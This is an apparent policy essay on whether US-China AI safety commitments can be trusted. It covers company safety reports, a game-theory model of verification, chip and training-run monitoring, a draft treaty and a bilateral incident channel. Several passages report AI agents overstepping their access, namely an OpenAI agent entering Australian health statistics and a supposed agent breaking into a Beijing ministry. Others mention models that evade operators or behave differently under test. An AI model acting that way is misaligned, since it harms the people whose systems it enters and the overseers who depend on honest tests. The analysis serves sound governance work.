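The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, four days after Xi's visit ended. *What's In A Name?*, a November article by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes it as voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls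 are due by 31 January 2027.

The auditors will therefore start work before anyone has settled what they should audit. Even so, an outside auditor can check whether a company follows its own framework, a check that no signatory promised in Seoul. It is too early to say whether the companies will comply, because the first deadline had not arrived by early December. A company that misses the deadline will face political embarrassment but no legal penalty under the accord.

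Leading American companies have a better record than Chinese ones of publishing frameworks, but they have not always acted on them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card, its equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. By the standard SemiAnalysis used, Gemini 2.5 Pro's report would count as late, and GPT-4.1 would count as having no report of its own.

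The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades companies from several countries by the same criteria. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the best overall grade and ranked OpenAI first on risk assessment. The three companies that failed were xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from Europe. The reviewers called inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one".

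Two of the three companies that failed had signed in Seoul. The third, DeepSeek, had not, although it had signed the Chinese commitments. The grades appeared in July, before DeepSeek's changes, and they give credit for public documents, so a company that tests in private loses marks. Still, they suggest that in both countries, whether a company signed is a poor guide to how careful it is.

Many countries also lack a reliable way to learn when AI systems fail. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for frontier risk. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The report's contributors included staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax. It calls for ways to check and track whether companies keep their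 safety commitments. Such checks would have been useful when Zhipu missed its deadline.

### Why Chinese companies improved

The summit commitments are the weakest of the three likely explanations for why the companies acted. Four of the six companies in the table never signed them, and Zhipu, which did, produced few visible results for two years. If signing had been the cause, Zhipu and MiniMax should have acted first, around the Paris deadline, and Tencent and Alibaba later. The summits probably influenced what the companies did once they decided to act. Tencent published a system card with outside testing and DeepSeek wrote a policy on systemic risk, both in formats that Western developers had made familiar.

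Commercial need explains more. A bank or hospital abroad will find it easier to approve a model that comes with an 81-page report, and the SemiAnalysis figures had just given buyers a reason to ask for one. Keeping a strong model closed also lets Alibaba charge for access. However, the two House chairmen did not list safety testing among the main reasons American companies choose Chinese models, and Moonshot's decision to weaken its own model is especially hard to explain by commercial need.

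The evidence for domestic control is stronger, mainly because the same companies behaved differently under binding rules than under voluntary promises. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers praised Chinese companies for practices that domestic regulation covers, such as labelling AI-made content and reporting incidents. On some of these measures, the rules gave Chinese companies "stronger baseline accountability" than their Western competitors. Most of the Chinese companies published nothing on frontier risk, which only voluntary promises covered. This fits Asia Society's finding that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance.

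The timing also fits this explanation. In July the commerce ministry was discussing limits on overseas access to China's best models, Framework 3.0 followed in September, and officials then announced the planned law. A company that expected officials to ask about loss of control had good reason to prepare its answer early. Thorbecke adds that a party so concerned with control has little wish to let autonomous systems operate unchecked, even while officials publicly dismiss existential threats as American fearmongering.

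Domestic control does not fully explain what developers did. Tencent probably published its outside evaluations for customers and foreign critics, since no known Chinese rule required publication and a regulator could have read them in private. Models had also become more capable. A developer in 2024 could plausibly think its model too weak to be dangerous, but MiniMax could hardly think so after M4 proved able to attack the company's own systems. Companies in any country would respond to such a danger, regardless of what they had signed.

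For 813 of the 857 releases, the developers had published nothing about safety. Some people whom Asia Society interviewed argued that American chip controls make safety worse by leaving Chinese laboratories less compute for testing. The argument has some merit, since a thorough search for dangerous abilities can require thousands of long test runs, but a company needs almost no compute to publish the results of tests it has already run.

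If domestic control is the main cause, Washington has more to gain from talking to the regulators writing China's AI law than from collecting more company signatures at a summit. Those regulators could require every Chinese frontier developer, including those that have never signed anything abroad, to test for loss of control before release. They could also drop the requirement if it began to slow the industry, and foreign governments would have little say.

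## When a joint safety commitment can be believed

A Chinese or American regulator can order developers to test for loss of control, then quietly drop the order a year later. The other government might not notice for months. How far each government should rely on the other's safety commitment therefore depends on what the other would gain by breaking it and how likely a breach is to be detected.

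### A game with invented numbers

A simple game makes the two conditions precise. Two countries each choose whether to restrain their most dangerous AI work or to race. The table shows what one country gets from each choice, using illustrative numbers.

| Its choice | The other side restrains | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

Each country does better by racing whatever the other does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if the other holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du apply the term to the US and China in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026). They say Washington fears that slowing down would let China catch up, while Beijing fears that it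 would fall further behind.

Now suppose each side can check on the other. Let p be the chance that the other side restrains, and d the chance that it catches cheating and responds, for example by racing too. A side that cheats gets a payoff of 1 instead of 4 if the other side catches it and responds.

- Restraint brings 3 if the other side also restrains and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 3p on average.
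- Racing brings at least 1 in every case, and 3 more if the other side restrained and did not answer the cheating. It is worth 1 + 3p(1 − d).

Restraint is at least as good as racing when p × d is 1/3 or more. A country that is certain its rival will show restraint (p = 1) will keep its word if the rival has at least a one-in-three chance of catching and answering cheating, but the chance must be at least two in three if the country thinks its rival's restraint is only as likely as not (p = 0.5). When p is below 1/3, even perfect detection is not enough, because the country is too likely to be restraining alone.

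Whether a commitment can be believed depends on the payoff from racing alone as well as the chance of detection. If that payoff is 5, the chance of detection needed at p = 1 rises from 1/3 to 1/2. If it is only 2, a country loses by cheating on a partner who restrains, because restraint would have given it 3. Its only remaining reason to race is fear that the other side will. Restraint is then at least as good as racing whenever p is at least 1/2, even with no chance of detection.

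| Racing alone pays | Detection needed at p = 1 | Detection needed at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | None | None |

In this game, a country that restrains itself while its rival races gets 0, even if it catches the rival. If it caught the rival early enough, it could start racing in time and get 1. In the ordinary case, where a country gets 4 from racing alone, that would lower the required chance of detection at p = 0.5 from 2/3 to 1/2. Checks that work within weeks are therefore more valuable than those that take a year, even if both catch the same share of cheats.

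### What each instrument can change

Summits may raise p, though probably not by much. A government that plans to race can sign a declaration as easily as one that plans to hold back, so others learn little from its signature. They would learn more from seeing it keep, for years, a promise that requires sacrifice, though a change of government can undo even that.

Verification raises d by making cheating easier to detect, but d also depends on whether anyone responds. If inspectors detect two-thirds of cheating and their government responds to half of what they detect, d is 1/3. That is just enough for a country that fully trusts its rival and far too little for one that does not.

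Chip controls and capability leads change the payoffs differently for the two countries. Suppose a shortage of chips cuts China's payoff from racing alone from 4 to 3.5, while the resulting lead raises the American payoff to 5. With p = 1, China would keep its word if the United States had a one-in-five chance of catching it breaking the commitment, but the United States would keep its word only if China had a one-in-two chance. The country that is ahead would therefore have to open its laboratories to closer inspection than its rival, which is the opposite of what most supporters of chip controls intend.

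Science can also change the payoffs, or at least how leaders see them. If the International AI Safety Report convinced both presidents that an uncontrollable model is worthless to whoever builds it, each would value racing alone at closer to 2 than 4. Convincing leaders of this may be a better use of the summits than collecting signatures.

### Which payoffs fit which risk

A joint commitment to prevent models from helping with biological weapons is the easiest to believe. A terrorist could use an American model against Americans, so Washington gains from safeguards even if Beijing has none. A country that adopts them alone might get a payoff of 2 instead of 0, and one that goes without them might get at most 2. Safeguards then give each country a higher payoff whatever the other does, so the commitment doesn't depend on trust or on detecting violations.

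Loss of control is harder to classify because the payoffs depend on what each leader believes. A leader who expects an unfinished system to escape its operators will see little gain in building it first, while one who expects the engineers to cope will value that gain at 4 or 5. Xi Jinping has repeatedly asked for measures against loss of control, while Donald Trump has usually dismissed the danger. If their public remarks reflect what they think, they are playing different games. Xi could keep an agreement on trust, but the same agreement would need checks to hold Trump to it.

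Both countries would be strongly tempted to break a promise to limit offensive cyber ability, since both have agencies that would use it. The same is true of a general cap on training, at least while the two countries' models are close in ability. In these cases, an unverified promise from either country deserves very little trust.

### Commitments that need no trust

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) expects no binding agreements "with real teeth" for now. Each country would make the most important decisions internally, for the sake of its own security. The Brookings article borrowed its idea of "parallel" action from Sheehan.

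Talks would still have two uses. The first is to improve both sides' safety work, mainly by comparing ways to test whether a model can find new pathogens or evade its operators. Sheehan admits that testing for an ability can come close to building it, and suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. Americans should want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. He also thinks Washington should learn from China's system of registering and testing models, though not copy it.

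Talks can also show each side what the other is doing. Leaders who know nothing about a rival's safeguards will assume there are none and hurry. Sheehan does not expect officials to take each other's word, but he thinks a long technical conversation makes it fairly clear whether the other side has seriously studied a risk, and that this helps predict its conduct.

This is sensible, and it is about as much as the two governments have been willing to try. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent hoped for in November is one example. Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, also thought the two sides might begin by sharing technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

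The plan has two weaknesses. First, better information raises p only if that information is reassuring. An American official who learned that Chinese developers had published nothing about safety for 813 of 857 releases would probably have trusted them less. Second, nobody can measure gains in safety as exactly as the 25-to-2 comparison implies, and for a cyberattack test the two numbers might be reversed.

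Sheehan accepts the larger limit, which is that self-interest will lead a government to spend three weeks on tests but not to give up a model that its military wants. He treats binding agreements as "a bonus" and says his approach may prove insufficient, depending on how the technology develops. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called for the September talks to address the speed of development itself. Parallel action cannot produce a slowdown, because a country that slows down alone gets a payoff of 0.

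Sheehan also opposes trading safety commitments for chips, arguing that a half-hearted concession will not make AI safe when even willing engineers find that hard. This argument is persuasive for safety research, which nobody can do well under orders from a rival. It is less persuasive for a limit on training runs, where what matters is that a country complies, whatever its motives.

### What outsiders can check

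| What to check | Main methods | How intrusive | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Sales records, power use, satellite images, site visits | Low from outside, high on site | Smuggled chips, unreported domestic production, small sites |
| Large training runs | Usage reports, electronic challenges to chips, resident inspectors | High | Runs split between sites, better training methods |
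| Test results | Outside testers repeat the tests | Medium to high | Versions the developer withholds, models that behave differently under test |
| Incidents | System logs, reports from victims | Low to medium | Failures that never leave the company |

Chips are the best place to start verifying a commitment. Belfield compared their supply with that of nuclear goods in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list, but many of the steps in making an AI chip are each carried out by only one to three companies. An inspector who could see those companies' sales would know roughly how many chips exist and who first bought them.

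A large training run is also hard to hide. Engineers measure its size by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, according to Belfield, and several governments have used 10^26 as a threshold for closer scrutiny. Nvidia's H100 chip does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second and achieves perhaps 40% of that in training. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take 100,000 chips a month, and the chips alone would draw about 70 megawatts. Satellite images or electricity company records would reveal a site of that size.

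Learning what the chips are doing is harder. Belfield describes a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit in which an auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an unreported run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work, so a company can keep its secrets. Similar exchanges can narrow down where a chip is. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, counting the trip both ways, is at most 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in Shanghai. A slow answer proves much less, since network congestion can also delay a reply from a nearby chip.

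Such methods were not ready to support a treaty in late 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, still listed tamper-resistant mechanisms on chips as something for governments to develop. Until those mechanisms exist, they wrote, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips. No agreement gives American or Chinese inspectors that access to the other country's data centres. The checks that appeared in 2026 were national, such as American reporting rules for chip sales and the auditors six American companies have promised to hire.

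Inspection is also risky, because an inspector inside a data centre could learn how a rival trains its models. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) argues that the danger of cooperating depends on the area. Counting chips reveals little, but watching a training run reveals much more, and repeating a weapons test requires access to the model itself.

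Counting chips and training runs cannot detect theft, because a thief gets a finished model without training anything. In 2024 Belfield reported that no company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. At that level, a developer can probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees.

### A treaty that would need all of it

Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a full agreement for the United States and China to lead. They start from the belief that superintelligence, their term for AI much more capable than people at everything, could cause human extinction, and that developers are not on course to make it safe. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable.

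The agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. This is far stricter than a halt at the frontier, because the ban starts at a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. DeepSeek's R1, at about 4 × 10^24, would have exceeded the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, and because better methods get more out of the same compute every year.

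Governments would have to find existing chips and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At the speeds used above, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so a single small laboratory could not break the ban. But it could reach 10^22 in under three weeks, and so complete a run without the required approval.

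A determined government could secretly break a low limit on training compute. About 325 chips could complete a run of 10^24 operations in three months. They would cost around $10 million and fit into some 40 servers, and smugglers have had little trouble hiding quantities like that. A run of 10^26 operations in the same time would need a hundred times as many chips, at about $1 billion. A higher limit is therefore easier to check, but it permits models that may already be dangerous.

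Limits on compute would also erode unless governments stopped people from finding better training methods. The draft therefore bans some research and would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the ban. Enforcement is the least convincing part of the draft, because a discovery may need only a few researchers and a modest cluster, and a Chinese scientist who reported a secret state project to foreign inspectors would take an enormous risk.

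Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful AI, surrender the American lead, impose costs on industry and markets, risk leaks through inspection, and open some paths to authoritarian abuse. They also say that the political will for it does not exist. Nothing in 2026 suggests that this has changed. Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) on the day the two presidents met in Shenzhen.

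They make a good case against a pause limited to one or two countries, though. In 2025 they estimated that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by only the United States and China would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. The gap between the two countries is now about three months, so the first estimate looks too high.

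By this argument, two presidents who fully shared the fear behind the draft would need little verification of each other, because neither would see anything to gain from racing alone. Inspections are needed when leaders doubt the danger or suspect that the other side does, but those leaders are also the least likely to let inspectors in.

### What the nuclear treaty can teach

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been tested for more than fifty years. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology. Belfield proposes a similar bargain for AI, in which an international agency would certify each country's rules for frontier AI and only certified countries could import the best chips.

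The nuclear record shows how both halves of d, detection and response, can fail. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and let inspectors into the sites it declared, while it worked on enriching uranium elsewhere. Inspectors learned the extent of this only after the Gulf War of 1991, and the IAEA then obtained wider powers to look for undeclared activity. In 1992, inspectors noticed that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not add up, but no government found a response that stopped the country from leaving the treaty in 2003 and testing a bomb in 2006.

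Still, most countries that could have built nuclear weapons have not. A verification system can therefore be worth having even if a determined government can evade it, as long as most members have little wish to cheat.

The comparison fails on the point that matters most for Washington and Beijing, because the treaty mainly restrained states without nuclear weapons, whereas a limit on frontier AI would bind the two leaders themselves. A closer precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of ground-launched missiles and let inspectors into each other's sites. It lasted until 2019, when Washington withdrew and accused Russia of cheating. A limit on AI would be harder to verify, because inspectors can count missiles, which have no civilian use, but the same chips can serve a hospital and train a forbidden model.

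Belfield's incentive also puts pressure only on China, because the United States and its partners control most of the supply of the best chips and could withhold them. That pressure would weaken once Huawei's chips were good enough.

Finally, plutonium does not become more powerful with time, so the IAEA has been able to base its inspections for decades on the same figure, 8 kilograms, which it treats as roughly enough for a bomb. If better methods halved the compute needed to train a given AI model each year, after five years a run of 10^24 operations would do what takes 3.2 × 10^25 today, more than GPT-4 used. Belfield acknowledges that large improvements in algorithms or in training across scattered sites would make the nuclear model much less attractive. An AI treaty would need a limit that its members could lower every year, and they would have to renegotiate it when each knew exactly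 what it would lose from the change.

### One warning on the incident channel

The incident channel requires much less of either government, so it is a fairer test of what they can do now. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that Bessent, in his speech of 10 November 2026, described it as a direct way for either country to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its models. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements had still not specified who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert, or what should happen after one.

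In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into Australian health statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. Suppose the next such agent gets into a health ministry's system in Beijing at night, and the company notices after two hours.

Whether an event counts as an AI incident depends on whose definition the governments adopt. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) soon after the May summit, Elmgren and Koh would cover sudden events in which an AI system endangers life or property so badly that they require "an urgent large-scale response". *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes to escalate some cases immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm, including help with weapons of mass destruction,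 stolen model weights and a developer's loss of control. According to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), the American proposal was about incidents that could threaten national security.

| Definition | Agent enters a health statistics system | Criminals steal a frontier model | AI error misleads a navy about a ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elmgren and Koh | Probably not | Yes | Doubtful, since they want a civilian channel |
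| *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* | Yes, if the developer lost control | Yes | No, it leaves out military use |
| American proposal | Unclear | Probably | Possibly |

The first definition would keep the line free of trivial calls, but it would miss the Beijing case, where nobody is in danger but Chinese officials might mistake an accident for espionage. A definition for two rivals should therefore include any AI agent that enters the other country's government or infrastructure networks without permission, however little it does there.

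The ship example also has a reported precedent. TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* (2026) relays a CNN report, based on sources connected to the American military, that the United States nearly moved to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East in the spring. The report of a planned interception does not support the headline's claim that war was close. But a channel for civilian accidents would not have helped, because the people about to act on the AI's error did not yet know it was an error.

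Bessent's phrase "its models" leaves another gap. If a gang in a third country used downloaded Kimi weights to attack an American hospital, the model would be Chinese, but Chinese companies and officials might not know about the attack. The Americans would know, but the model would not be theirs, so a rule that covers only a country's own models would not require either side to call.

Before one government can call the other, the company has to tell its own government. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American side, because it already hosts a centre for nuclear risk messages. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has testing agreements with the main developers, would give technical help. On the Chinese side they suggest the foreign ministry together with the internet regulator, which understands models and has good access to the leadership. Since they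 wrote, the Treasury and Vice-Premier He Lifeng's economic officials have taken charge of the talks, but neither group is an obvious choice to take an emergency call at night and understand a description of a runaway agent.

They would keep the channel away from the armed forces because military lines have gone unanswered or unused during political crises. China did not answer calls on the hotline between Washington and Beijing after American bombs hit its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. The defence telephone link, which requires 48 hours' notice for a call, was not used during the crises over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the Chinese balloon in 2023. However, the hotline between the capitals was not purely military, so a civilian host may not be enough to ensure that calls are answered.

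In a short first message, the caller could usefully disclose when the agent got out, which systems it has entered, the network addresses it is using, whether it is still running, and how to block it. The caller can leave out the model's weights, its training and the purpose of the test. Elmgren and Koh would likewise limit the line to technical facts and exclude arguments about blame and exchanges of intelligence.

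The receiving side still has to decide whether to believe the message. Suppose the American official says that the company will shut the agent down at 04:10, and the intrusion stops at 04:10. This proves that the Americans control the agent, but it does not rule out espionage, because an intelligence agency could also stop its own operation on time. A warning that arrives before the Chinese side has noticed anything is better evidence, because a spy has no reason to announce a break-in that is going well. An early warning is therefore more believable as well as more useful, but the caller has to give it while still knowing very little and will probably have to correct it later.

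Either side might stay silent because the caller bears the burden of disclosure, as Zhang and Du point out, and may also show attackers where it is weak. On the American side, the company could face lawsuits, and officials might hope that China never notices. If the agent came from a classified project, they could say very little about it. A Chinese caller would have similar reasons for silence, and would also risk revealing chips that Washington did not know about.

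In the game, a government is tempted to stay silent about an incident when the other side is unlikely to discover it independently. Better detection therefore makes voluntary warnings more likely, because a government that expects discovery would rather break the news itself. A promise not to punish a government for what it reports would also encourage warnings, by making honesty less risky.

The receiving side can also fail. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as cited by EconoTimes, that the two countries lack a common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces this kind of problem to weak or divided agencies. It argues that support from the leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" if no office has the authority to judge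 models, set thresholds and follow up.

Godek and Elmgren of IAPS offer a plausible remedy in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, which proposes talks modeled on those the US and Chinese militaries regularly hold about safety at sea. Officials would agree on definitions and on how to notify each other, exchange routine information, and review each incident afterwards. A caller who gave false information would have to face the same people again at the review, which gives the next warning more weight. Elmgren's plan with Koh was for a civilian channel, but this one would include both military and civilian cyber specialists, so it could at least handle the case of the misidentified ship.

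Regular contact may matter more than the exact design of the channel. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. A monthly test call about a minor fault would take very little effort and would require each government to name the person who answers. If one side didn't answer during the next dispute over Taiwan or chips, the other would learn how far it could rely on the line before an emergency occurred.
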